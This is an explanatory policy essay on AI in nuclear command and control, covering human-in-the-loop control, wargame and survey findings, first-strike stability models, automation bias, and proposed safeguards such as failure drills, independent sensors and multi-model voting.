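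The most worrying result for human control is that many vulnerable teams protected themselves by giving lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch or by automating the launch. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on its command system. Under that order, a computer fault that looked like a cyberattack could have started a nuclear war. Governments that have promised to keep a human in the loop could also be tempted to delegate or automate the launch if they believed an enemy might cut the human off.

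Schneider and colleagues do not say exactly how many teams did this. Players in a three-hour game also give up control more easily than a president would, and only 16% of these players described themselves as nuclear experts. The researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon stronger than any real one is likely to be. The teams had no opponent, so they never faced the consequences of their plans.

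The game also tested fear of being unable to launch, not doubts about whether a warning was true. Leaders who cannot rely on their missiles have a reason to avoid a nuclear war, but that reason may not apply when they distrust their radar instead. Tampering with information might therefore not produce the restraint seen in the game.

### How an attacker can be misled

The Arms Control Association worries that a government might take dangerous risks out of overconfidence in an attack it had prepared, such as poisoning its rival's data. The wargame supports this concern, and the laboratory results suggest another reason for it. An attacker usually has to practise on an imitation of the rival's system. In the laboratory work, the patterns that did best against aerial images on a computer were not the ones that did best outdoors. A cyber weapon could likewise work on the imitation and fail on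 the real system, and its owner might discover this only after sending bombers on the assumption that the other side could neither see them nor respond.

The defender cannot easily correct this mistake. To convince a rival that an attack would fail, the defender would have to reveal how its own systems work, which would help the rival design a better attack. In a game run by Schneider and colleagues, uncertainty led to restraint, so they suggest making networks visibly harder to disable as a whole, which would leave attackers less certain of success.

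### Heavy testing and separate networks

Two counterarguments are that armed forces test their systems far more strictly than companies do, and that they keep nuclear networks separate from all others. Testing finds many faults, but a system trained and tested on the same simulation can pass by relying on a quirk of that simulation. Tests against deliberate attack were also poorly developed as recently as 2025. A presentation by DARPA (2025) showed that the Pentagon had established phases in which teams attack its computer networks to find weaknesses, but none for the security of AI. Secret programmes for nuclear systems may be better.

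Keeping a nuclear network separate makes intrusion much harder, since an attacker needs a way into a closed network. But Schneider points out that if the separate network depends on a few large centres, an attacker knows exactly which ones to hit, and a deliberate first strike becomes more tempting. If nuclear and conventional forces share those centres, an attack meant for the conventional war may accidentally blind the nuclear forces. She considers a separate network with many small centres the most resilient against cyberattack, but also the least efficient and the most expensive.

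Many US sensors now serve both conventional and nuclear missions, according to Schneider. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's plan for connecting its conventional command networks also lists integration with nuclear command and control, where "appropriate", among its main aims. The United States is therefore not simply moving towards separating its conventional and nuclear systems.

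Even an isolated network has to take in some outside information. Early-warning officers need satellite data, intercepted messages and intelligence reports, and an opponent can influence all three without breaking into any system.

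## Does a human in the loop reassure the other side?

Crisis stability depends on two governments. Even if one checks its own warnings carefully, its rival also has to believe that no attack is coming. A human in the loop could help reassure the rival if it knew what that person did and mainly feared a mistake.

### When striking first looks like the smaller loss

Suppose a leader can either strike now or wait. Striking first costs *F*, because the other side retaliates with whatever survives. Being struck first costs *S*, which is more. If both sides wait, neither loses anything. Let *q* be the leader's estimate, after hearing all the warnings and advice, of the chance that the other side will attack. Striking costs *F* for certain and waiting costs *qS* on average, so a leader who wants the smallest expected loss strikes when *qS* is greater than *F*, or

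*q* > *F* / *S*

With *F* = 60 and *S* = 100, the leader strikes if the chance of an attack seems higher than 60%. If the other side's forces could survive and retaliate, striking first would save the leader very little, so *F* might be 95 and the threshold would rise to 95%. Ellsberg (1960) called this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*.

A faulty decision aid changes *q*, while survivable forces change the threshold. In the earlier example, one alarm during a crisis raised the chance of an attack from 1% to 91%, which exceeds a threshold of 60% but not one of 95%. A leader who also mistook a human reviewer's confirmation for independent evidence would put the chance at 99.5%, above both thresholds, when the correct figure was just under 95%. Survivable forces therefore better protect a leader against errors in the information, but a large enough error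 can still push *q* past the threshold.

The threshold depends on both sides' forces. A government that moves its missiles to submarines raises its rival's *F*, because the rival can no longer destroy them. It also lowers its own *S*, because it could still respond after an attack. Both leaders then need more evidence before they strike.

Extra weapons can have the opposite effect. Ellsberg considered a plan to put unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles at fixed sites in Europe. They would have added little to American retaliation, since a Soviet surprise attack could have destroyed them on the ground. But they would have made an American first strike more effective, which would have lowered *F* for Washington and raised *S* for Moscow, and so lowered the threshold in both capitals. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) similarly concluded that cutting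 the number of weapons did little for stability by itself and could even reduce it, because the types of weapon and how they were based mattered more.

The model leaves out a great deal, including leaders' options to raise the alert level, telephone the other side or order a limited strike. Waiting may also be harmful, especially for a country that is losing a conventional war. If waiting causes a loss of *W*, the threshold becomes (*F* − *W*) / (*S* − *W*). With *W* = 20, it falls from 60% to 50% for the leader in the first case, but only from 95% to 94% for the leader who faces survivable forces. The model also uses the same *F* whether or not the other side's missiles have already left their silos, although a strike on empty silos would achieve much less.

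Leaders also do not always calculate. Ellsberg himself listed impulsive decisions and unauthorised acts by subordinates among the ways deterrence could fail. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) studied games that are completely stable even though each side would gain by striking first, so a low threshold does not make war inevitable, because a leader's fear of attack must still rise above it.

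### What a rival can see

In this model, one side's human check reassures the other only by lowering *q*. But *q* includes both deliberate and mistaken attacks, and the check reduces only the chance of mistaken ones. Suppose a leader sees a 10% chance that a rival will attack deliberately and another 2% chance that its machines will cause an attack by mistake. If the rival added a perfect human check and the leader fully believed in it, *q* would fall from 12% to 10%. The check would lower *q* by more if the leader thought the rival's machines were very unreliable.

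A person who can refuse a machine's recommendation to strike can also accept it, or order a strike that no machine recommended. A promise that the president will decide does little to reassure a rival government that already distrusts that president.

The rival also has to take the promise on trust. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) think governments are highly unlikely to share their software, because an enemy might find a weakness in it.

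This kind of uncertainty can last for decades. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, so it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. In the usual account, once someone activated the system, it used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. Perimeter therefore seems to have kept a human in the loop, but experts still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

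Spies and intercepted messages might reveal more. A rival would have good reason to believe them over a public statement, because a government that had automated its forces could still claim to keep a human in charge.

### Why a government might want less human control

Human control can make a government's threats less believable. Using nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate would be close to suicide, so a rival may expect a human leader to back down at the last moment, which a computer programmed to fire would not do. Strategists compare handing the decision to a computer to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken.

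*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested the idea in Britain with an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, humans control the Russian weapons, while in the other, an AI system will launch them automatically if Russia's early-warning system detects a NATO attack. The researchers asked how likely Russia was to carry out the threat, and whether Britain should join a NATO attack anyway.

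| Compared with the human-controlled threat, the automated one... | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 members of parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made Russian nuclear use seem more likely | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No; about 39% in both cases |
| Reduced support for defying Russia | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
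| Made an accidental launch seem more likely | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | Not significantly |

The clearest change in the first survey was that the share who strongly opposed defying Russia rose from 10.9% to 20%. Still, between 42% and 47% of the public supported defying Russia, depending on the version. The researchers also told respondents explicitly in the first survey that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. They removed this sentence from the later surveys, which may be why they found a weaker effect on support in the second.

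The politicians' answers do not fit the simple threshold. They thought Russian nuclear use was equally likely in both versions, but they were less willing to risk it when a machine was in control. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimates, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer. Backing down might also have seemed easier to justify to voters. But the nine-point difference represents only about ten politicians, and all the politicians saw both versions, so they could tell what the researchers had changed.

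The question about accidents comes closest to measuring whether a human in the loop reassures a rival. The public thought an accidental launch less likely under human control. The members of parliament, who are more like the people who would make the decision, showed no significant difference. A modest difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 117, but the result gives little support to the idea that human control would reassure a foreign government.

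The surveys also don't test whether a rival would believe that the automated system was on, because participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed it. In reality, a government could get some of the benefit by bluffing, and its rivals would know that. But Schwartz and Horowitz point out that even a reasonable chance that the system is on might make a rival consider backing down.

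A successful automated threat may prevent a battle by keeping NATO out of Estonia. But while the system was on, a false alarm in Russia's early warning could lead to a nuclear launch with nobody there to question the alarm.

### Can AI find the forces that are meant to survive?

Survivable forces keep the threshold high only while leaders believe those forces would survive an attack. AI could weaken that belief. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that autonomous systems capable of attacking nuclear forces could threaten second-strike capability even if armed forces keep AI out of their nuclear weapon systems. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches would not cover, for example, a drone that follows a truck carrying missiles.

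Submarines are the hardest to find. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told 80,000 Hours that AI might help by combining noisy data from sonar, from sensors that measure how a steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, and from satellite radar that might pick up a faint wake. Underwater drones could extend the search, particularly in narrow passages that submarines have to use.

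Winter-Levy doubts this would be enough. The search area is tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Most underwater drones have little endurance and cannot communicate far without giving themselves away. The defender can also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine to create false targets. He cites a paper by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

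An attacker would also have to find every submarine at about the same time, since a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads. If a navy had an independent 95% chance of finding each of ten submarines, it would have only about a 60% chance of finding them all. Still, some navies' submarines are easier to track than others. The United States was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and 1980s, because they were noisier than American ones and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

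The Arms Control Association thinks truck-mounted missile launchers may become vulnerable sooner. Drone swarms could watch for them while software combined radar, satellite and electronic data and learned the crews' routines. Horowitz objects that an attacker who finds a launcher still has to destroy it. The attacker has to send the location to a weapon, and the launcher may move before the weapon arrives.

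Recent wars offer some evidence. According to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 Iranian missile launchers in its 2025 campaign, about a third of the total. Ukraine hit some 40 Russian aircraft, including strategic bombers, with small drones hidden in cargo trucks. Both operations relied on long preparation and secret agents, so we can learn little from them about what AI adds. A country that lost a third of its nuclear launchers could also still retaliate with the rest.

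CSIS also modelled an American nuclear attack on China in the 2030s. Even if China had dispersed its mobile missiles beforehand, it might have at most 22 launchers left, with fewer than 30 working warheads. CSIS attributes this mainly to China's choice of forces and the accuracy of American weapons. It concludes that attempting such an attack would be dangerous, partly because it would use up warheads that the United States needs to deter Russia.

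These doubts depend on the defender having time to adapt. Winter-Levy accepts that AI might invent detection methods that nobody can foresee, and his co-author Nikita Lalwani says that very rapid progress could change the assessment. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* takes the threat more seriously, but the attack it describes would be hard to carry out. The attacker has to prevent a launch on warning while destroying all the submarines within minutes and finding the mobile launchers.

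The difficulty of a disarming strike restrains the attacker more than it reassures the defender. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply trust an AI system to have located all of China's nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader could not count on the president's caution, and might fear an attack that no American president would dare to order. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a RAND report quoted by Government Executive (2018), likewise said that even a modest improvement in combining data on enemy missiles "might substantially undermine a state's sense of security".

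The Arms Control Association expects a government in this position to put more warheads on missiles that it can launch on warning. That government's leaders would then have only minutes to question an alarm. One country could therefore weaken the human check in another by using AI to hunt missiles, without breaking its own promise of human control.

### Which governments will take risks with AI

The same fear is behind Horowitz's hypothesis that states confident in their second-strike capability will take fewer risks with AI. Such a state has a lot to lose if its system is unreliable, and responding faster gains it little. A state that fears losing its leaders and weapons in the first minutes of a war may prefer a risky AI system to being unable to retaliate.

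Horowitz's examples fit the hypothesis. American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI at the core of the nuclear system. In 2016 the general in charge of the air force's nuclear bombers said of the planned B-21, "I like the man in the loop". Russia, which is weaker than the United States in conventional forces, has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as Poseidon, a torpedo that could in theory wait for years near an enemy coast. Horowitz expects automation to tempt North Korea and perhaps Pakistan more than it tempts the United States.

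He presents this as a question for future evidence, and these cases could not settle it. Russia and North Korea are also autocracies, and Horowitz suggests that autocrats may like automation for a different reason, because it reduces their dependence on soldiers who might disobey. Singer expects the reverse. China is a useful test because, if CSIS is right, China's forces are fairly vulnerable, so the hypothesis would predict some interest in automation. Yet China has joined the United States in affirming human control, and Singer cites a study of Chinese military AI projects that found none for nuclear decisions. Such a study might miss secret projects, but so far China looks more cautious than the hypothesis would suggest.

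If Horowitz is right, promises of human control will be least reliable where a false alarm is most dangerous, because a government with a low threshold for striking first would also have the strongest reason to automate.

### When a limited strike hits a shared system

Two governments may both want to keep a war conventional and still fail, because a conventional strike can hit a radar that the other side also needs for nuclear warning. Strategists call this overlap between conventional and nuclear systems "entanglement". The defender may mistake a limited strike on air defences for the start of a nuclear attack.

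In the model, losing the radar raises *q* and lowers the threshold for striking. Suppose the defender had put the chance of a nuclear attack at 10%, with *F* = 60 and *S* = 100. Losing the radar makes an attack look more likely, so *q* rises to 45%. It also makes an attack harder to detect and answer, so *S* rises to 150 and the threshold falls from 60% to 40%. Neither change alone would make the defender strike, but both together would. Submarines help less here than they do against a direct attack on missiles, because a leader who loses the communications network may be unable to send them an order.

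Military staffs normally check their plans for this danger. The Arms Control Association accepts that AI could help them assess more options more thoroughly. But software trained on incomplete data could give too little weight to the risk and propose a target that serves the enemy's nuclear forces. An officer who saw the radar listed only as an air defence site might approve the strike without realising that the radar also served those forces. If the weapons also had some autonomy, each part of the organisation might assume that another had considered the risk of escalation.

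Horowitz is less worried about conventional war. Nuclear-armed countries already plan for conventional defeat and for decisions under pressure, so he doubts that even a rapid defeat would necessarily undermine deterrence. He makes an exception for shared command systems, which a purely conventional war could put at risk.

Drones add another way to misread events. A reconnaissance drone near a missile base might be looking for conventional targets, but the other side could think it was preparing for a first strike. A software fault could also crash the drone into a launcher, which the Arms Control Association warns might look like the start of a pre-emptive attack in a tense crisis. A promise of human control could make this worse. If the drone's owner had promised that a human approved every use of force, the other side would have more reason to think that someone had ordered the damage.

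## Can AI aids make human decisions in a crisis safer?

A leader who turns down an AI aid still relies on fallible human judgement. The officers at the screens may have been awake all night, and the leader may already believe the worst about the other side. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that tired, angry or undertrained people make mistakes in war that cost lives. Pogrebna and Paul cite the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which misperception and rigid assumptions brought nuclear powers close to catastrophe with no AI involved. The crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner even though their equipment had its correct altitude. An aid that makes mistakes can therefore still make a crisis safer, provided that its users make fewer dangerous mistakes with it than they would have made alone.

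### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

Researchers have often compared people with and without AI in fields such as medicine, education and programming. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find and read them. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. The same researchers had found a similar advantage of 0.64 standard deviations in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (2024), which mostly covered older kinds of AI.

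In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from the earlier review, in which people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses when a person and a machine working together can outperform both the person alone and the machine alone. If they always keep an answer they agree on, the pair outperforms the machine only if the person rightly overrules it more often than wrongly, and outperforms the person only if the person rightly defers to the machine more often than wrongly.

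For example, suppose that, working alone, a machine is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and a person in 800. The person is right in 60 of the 100 cases the machine gets wrong, and wrong in 160 of the 900 it gets right, so they disagree in 220 cases. If the person overrules the machine in a random half of these, they correct 30 of its mistakes but spoil 80 of its right answers. The pair then gets 850 right, which is better than the person alone but worse than the machine, as in the reviews. The pair can beat the machine only if the person knows when to overrule it. A person who did so in 45 of the 60 cases and only 20 of the 160 would raise the total to 925.

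In seven medical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found that people corrected a machine less because it performed much better than they did, which they call a "dominance trap". They also found that, despite some automation bias, a person and a machine together could still outperform either one alone, as long as they tended to make different mistakes.

For nuclear decisions, the comparison with people alone matters more, because nobody is seriously proposing to let AI decide on a launch. That comparison favours using AI, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI helped people most when it was better than they were at the task, and nobody knows whether a warning system would be better than its officers in an unfamiliar crisis. People also gained more when they and the AI did different parts of the work, and when the AI explained its answers. These are only associations, and results varied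 so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular use.

The result on explanations seems to conflict with the earlier experiment in which explanations made people less likely to notice wrong answers. The two findings could both be true if explanations help people use right answers more than they hinder people from catching wrong ones. That trade-off would be worthwhile in most jobs, but not where one wrong answer could start a war.

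### Minutes saved

AI might help with early warning by giving leaders more time. Horowitz argues that if software recognises a launch sooner, a leader can deliberate instead of relying on intuition, and has less reason to launch hastily on a false warning. Messmer adds that leaders could use the extra time to de-escalate.

Even a little more time could matter. In the model of inadvertent nuclear war described earlier, about 40% of false alarms from one kind of sensor would still be unresolved when a president had to respond to an apparent submarine attack. On the same assumptions, another two minutes would reduce that to 22%.

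It is less clear where the two minutes would come from. In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, Sankaran (2019) points out that American satellites already detect a launch within seconds, and expects AI to improve this highly automated system only slightly. Most of the time saved would have to come later, when people work out what the signal means and explain it to one another.

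The extra time must also go to someone who will use it to think. The duty officer who alerted the bomber crews in June 1980 was following a standing instruction, so a faster warning would only have made the crews start their engines sooner. An earlier warning would help a president more, because the missile's arrival sets the deadline and the president would have longer to decide before it. But a government could still lose this benefit. Horowitz warns that a government that trusted its warning software completely might employ fewer watch officers, the people most likely to use the extra minutes to question an alarm.

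### Catching a false alarm

AI could also compare more sources than a few officers can, and point out when the sources disagree. Depp and Scharre think well-implemented AI could reduce nuclear risk partly by improving early warning in this way.

An AI aid might have made the false alarm of November 1979 more dangerous. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have treated the alarm as real, because a realistic test contains the same data as a real attack. That holds if the system received only the output of NORAD's computers, but if it also received the direct sensor feeds, it might have detected the contradiction at once, as officers did.

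Sankaran proposes an algorithm that would argue that an alarm is false. He hopes it would do for every leader what a few doubting officers, such as Petrov, have done by instinct. Its value would depend on how often it found no serious contradiction, both in false alarms and in real attacks. In the earlier hypothetical example, an alarm during a crisis had a 91% chance of being real. Suppose the algorithm finds a serious contradiction in 80% of false alarms but only 5% of real attacks. If it found one, the chance of an attack would fall to 38%, and if it found none, the chance would rise to 98%. An algorithm that argued equally persuasively every time would leave the chance at 91%.

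Sankaran suggests training the algorithm on past false alarms. There have been few serious ones, and no real attacks to compare them with, so the algorithm might learn to call every alarm false. It might do better if it checked for specific contradictions, such as when one sensor detects a missile and another that should detect it does not. Engineers could test this approach on ordinary rocket launches.

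### Knowing what is routine

One of the more promising uses of AI is to help officials recognize routine military activity, because developers have years of real data on it but no real nuclear attacks to learn from. Software could record every convoy and base closure it detects, and then show a nervous official that the same missile brigade drives the same road every spring.

AI aids may already have made decisions safer in one crisis. During a recent crisis between India and Pakistan, analytic tools reportedly helped clarify activity at Pakistani military bases, reducing the risk that someone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations. This account is second-hand and does not identify the tool, its users or the movements, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

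Accounts of the May 2025 crisis, the most recent major one between India and Pakistan, credit people with containing it. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), based on 30 interviews with experts and former officials, says the fighting ended after the two countries' heads of military operations came to an agreement over their hotline, following diplomacy that involved the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also thinks Indian and Pakistani leaders have been rather good at containing escalation. Better analysis could have helped those leaders stay calm, but nobody has shown that they would have misread the movements without it. South Asian Voices warns that AI targeting systems could make escalation harder to control in a future crisis, because of automation bias and outputs that are hard to interpret.

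Knowing a rival's routine is also less useful once a crisis begins, when the reason for a military movement matters most. Software that can only tell normal from abnormal would raise an alert even if a frightened government were dispersing its missiles to protect them. And a government planning a surprise attack could hide its preparations inside a yearly exercise.

### Seeing the crisis from the other side

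To judge why a rival is moving its missiles, a leader has to imagine how the crisis looks to the rival. In a brief in Erskine's collection *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, the international relations scholars Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes think AI could help with this. They want leaders to have "security dilemma sensibility", which means being open to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear and that one's own actions caused it. AI could search historical records and current reports for patterns that human analysts miss, such as a rival raising its alert level each time the leader's own forces hold an exercise.

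Wheeler and Holmes apply the idea to the Cuban Missile Crisis and to Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that simulated a nuclear war. During Able Archer, parts of the Soviet armed forces moved to an unusual level of alert. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general, recommended that the United States not raise its readiness in response. According to Sankaran, a presidential advisory board later called this a "fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision", because Perroots did not know how tense the political situation had become.

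If an aid had shown Perroots that the Soviets were afraid of the exercise, he would have had a good reason for what he did by instinct. But an aid that showed only the Soviet alert might have led him to raise American readiness. Its effect would have depended on what it could infer about Soviet motives, and American analysts had no reliable record of those motives for it to learn from.

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* also discusses the Cuban crisis, but argues that an AI system trained on the doctrines and conventional wisdom of the time might have decided to launch nuclear weapons. Wheeler and Holmes do not propose giving AI the power to make that decision, but the same training could distort an AI adviser's account of the rival. One of the language models in Payne's games regularly predicted that its opponents would escalate further than they did.

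Wheeler and Holmes support their case with thought experiments, and nobody has yet tested whether an AI aid makes leaders more likely to recognise a rival's fear. They also warn that relying too much on AI could make diplomacy impersonal, when trust often depends on leaders meeting face to face. Scimex's summary of their work, *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, presents AI's unemotional perspective as an advantage, but Lin thinks that people without a genuine fear of nuclear war are probably not the best people to make these decisions.

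AI aids may be safest when used before a crisis. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions but wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how conflicts might escalate. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly describes the main effect of AI as helping people think differently about escalation and bargaining. If software lists five ways a rival might interpret a naval exercise, planners can use the list even if two are far-fetched, because they have weeks to discard them. They would find it much harder to correct a single probability they received during a crisis.

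### Three stages of trust

These benefits all depend on people trusting an aid about as much as it deserves. Horowitz expects trust in a new technology to develop in three stages. It begins with overconfidence, when people think the technology works better than it does and stop looking for errors. Disappointments and accidents then lead to distrust, which can last even while the technology improves. For example, leading Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loaders and repeaters that already worked well. People finally reach calibrated trust as they gain knowledge and experience.

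Horowitz thinks the danger to stability is greatest when people are overconfident in AI. Commanders might hand warning tasks to software that is not ready for them, or take risks in a crisis because they believe AI surveillance gives them an advantage. Distrust is dangerous too, since officers might ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. But he suggests that a little distrust of a good system could help protect against automation bias.

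His own examples suggest that overconfidence can last a long time. He cites the 2003 Patriot shootdowns and the 2009 Air France crash, but by 2003 the army had been training Patriot crews for over a decade, and airliners had used autopilots for much longer. Time corrects people's trust in a machine only if they find out when it was wrong. The cadets at West Point, for example, gave more weight to an adviser described as well tested, although it was no more accurate than the other.

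Officers get this feedback from routine alarms, which numbered in the thousands in 1979 and 1980, but there were only four serious alarms between January 1979 and June 1980. To be 95% confident that a system mishandles fewer than 1 in 100 serious alarms, its users would need to see it handle about 300 in a row without a mistake. At the rate of those 18 months, that would take more than a century, and each major change to the software would restart the count. Exercises can supply more cases, but only ones that somebody has thought of.

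Horowitz calls his model notional and says there is not yet enough evidence to tell how AI will affect nuclear stability. The model is most convincing for tools that people use every day and can check. A government could remain overconfident in a nuclear warning system for decades without an accident to correct it, or distrust a good system after one widely reported failure.

### Which uses are worth the risk

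Lin therefore judges each use of AI separately. At one extreme, he considers it absurd to let AI decide on a launch. At the other, nobody minds if an officer's word processor completes a sentence. For everything in between, he offers six tests, and thinks a use makes more sense the more of them it passes. Applied to three uses, they might come out as follows:

| Lin's test | Predicting when parts will fail | Learning a rival's routine in peacetime | Combining warning data during an alarm |
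|---|---|---|---|
| Are the stakes low? | Usually | Moderate | No |
| Do companies do something similar? | Yes | Yes, with satellite images | Only in part |
| Is there time to review the output? | Days | Days or weeks | Minutes |
| Can people find out if it was right? | Yes, by inspecting the part | Often, once the exercise ends | Soon for a false alarm; no real attacks to test it on |
| Can people manage without it? | Yes | Yes, more slowly | Only if they keep separate feeds and practise using them |
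| Can someone limit the damage from an error? | Yes | Usually | Before a launch, but not after |

Lin also thinks AI could help control who has access to nuclear weapons. The Pentagon continuously checks the people who work with them for problems such as debt, drug use or mental illness, and AI could flag cases for a person to review. It could also help confirm people's identities at the door, perhaps by how they walk. Neither use would help a president judge an alarm, but both could make an unauthorised act less likely, and a person would have time to correct a mistaken flag.

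Benjamin Zala, another contributor to Erskine's collection, would limit how governments use AI-assisted warning data. He would prioritize tasks such as calculating how to evade an incoming attack, or spotting anomalies that help verify arms control agreements. An error in those tasks could still be damaging, but would be less likely to make a leader fire first.

Lin says his six tests have no common scale, so a government has to decide whether a lack of time matters more than a lack of ground truth. The tests measure how risky an AI system would be in a job, but not how badly people do that job without it. A system that combines warning data during an alarm fails most of the tests. But it could be worth having if it caught false alarms that exhausted officers would have passed on, because even a small reduction in the chance of a mistaken nuclear launch would be worth far more than a perfect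 maintenance schedule. To find out whether the system helps, a government would have to test its officers with and without it, on the same alarms and under the same deadline.

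## What would make human control worth more?

Most critics of relying on a human in the loop want to keep the human and add other measures. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls human control necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed what it means or how to hold one another to it. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, report that advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, also worried that it was not enough, because new technology could make the information behind a decision unreliable.

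Proposed remedies range from better drills to different missiles. Hardly any have been publicly tested in a warning centre, so most of the evidence comes from other tasks and past alarms.

### Training and protecting the officer

Training that includes failures is meant to stop officers from trusting a machine just because it has always been right. In Burga's experiment, people who had seen the AI fail once were much less likely to launch on its false warning. Experience on the job is a poor substitute for this training because good systems seldom fail. The officer in the earlier example had an 82% chance of seeing no failures in 200 uses. If instructors planted a failure in one drill out of 50, the chance of seeing none in 200 drills would be 2%.

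CSET recommends that operators learn a decision aid's limits, that those involved in lethal operations pass an exam, and that units renew their certification regularly. It also recommends that an officer in each unit record the system's flaws and its users' mistakes, much as armed forces already record accidents. The main drawback is the time this takes, but bad drills could also do harm. Officers who practise only on false alarms may learn to reject real ones. Instructors also need to keep drills off the live system, since the false alarm of November 1979 came from a simulated attack.

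Officers could also record their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. Otherwise they may look only for evidence that supports it. In the aircraft experiments, people answered before seeing the advice, and fairly few followed it when it was wrong, though the order may not be the reason. But recording a judgement takes time, and people may cling to a wrong first answer. The method is more suitable for analysts who can read sensor data than for a president, who has none to read. No government promise so far requires it.

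An officer who expects punishment for refusing may not act on independent judgement. Suppose an officer cares only about blame, and would be blamed three times as much for wrongly overruling the machine as for wrongly following it. This officer will overrule it only if the chance that it is wrong exceeds 75%. Petrov was no more than 50% confident that the alarm was false, so with those incentives he would have confirmed the attack. Equal blame would lower the threshold to 50%, and a government that feared a mistaken launch more than a late one might want it lower still. Protecting officers from blame will also protect some who refuse carelessly. Commanders could limit this by judging officers on whether they checked the available evidence, whatever the outcome.

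Another idea is to require two people to agree. Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) reports that laureates and nuclear experts meeting in Chicago discussed calls for such rules. A second person can stop a reckless or unauthorised act, but may not catch a machine's mistake. In Skitka's study, pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone. Two officers would probably do better if each had a different source of information.

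### Evidence from outside the machine

Using physically different sensors guards against a single fault misleading both the machine and the person. Sunlight on clouds caused the false missile warning from Petrov's satellite. It could do the same to a second satellite of the same design, but not to a radar. The United States already requires two independent kinds of sensor for an alert. To keep the benefit as AI spreads, it would have to preserve the separate feeds even after software combines them, and pay people to watch them.

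Shaw and colleagues also suggest a "multi-model rule", under which several distinct AI models would vote on whether an attack was under way. The idea comes from a study based on 32 expert interviews, and the study did not test it. As a hypothetical example of what the rule might achieve, suppose each of three models misses 1 in 100 attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 in 1,000 quiet periods. Suppose also that their misses are independent, though their false alarms may not be.

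| Models that must agree | False alarms, if independent | False alarms, if a tenth of each model's have a cause that fools all three | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, working alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Two of three | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,400 |
| All three | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 34 |

If the three models share even a small cause of error, requiring all of them to agree adds almost no protection against false alarms and misses many more attacks. The language models that Gorbett and colleagues tested had more errors in common than these three do. Developers would therefore need to build the models from separate data and simulations, and keep each from seeing the others' output before it voted. This would be expensive, and it might still fail if every team simulated nuclear war from the same assumptions.

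Testing systems against attack could find weaknesses before an opponent does. But experts at a workshop knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to use more AI in nuclear command, according to *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation. FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* calls for a framework that addresses hazards including automation bias and software vulnerabilities. Shaw and colleagues suggest starting with standards for simulated data, which one of the experts they interviewed said needs great care.

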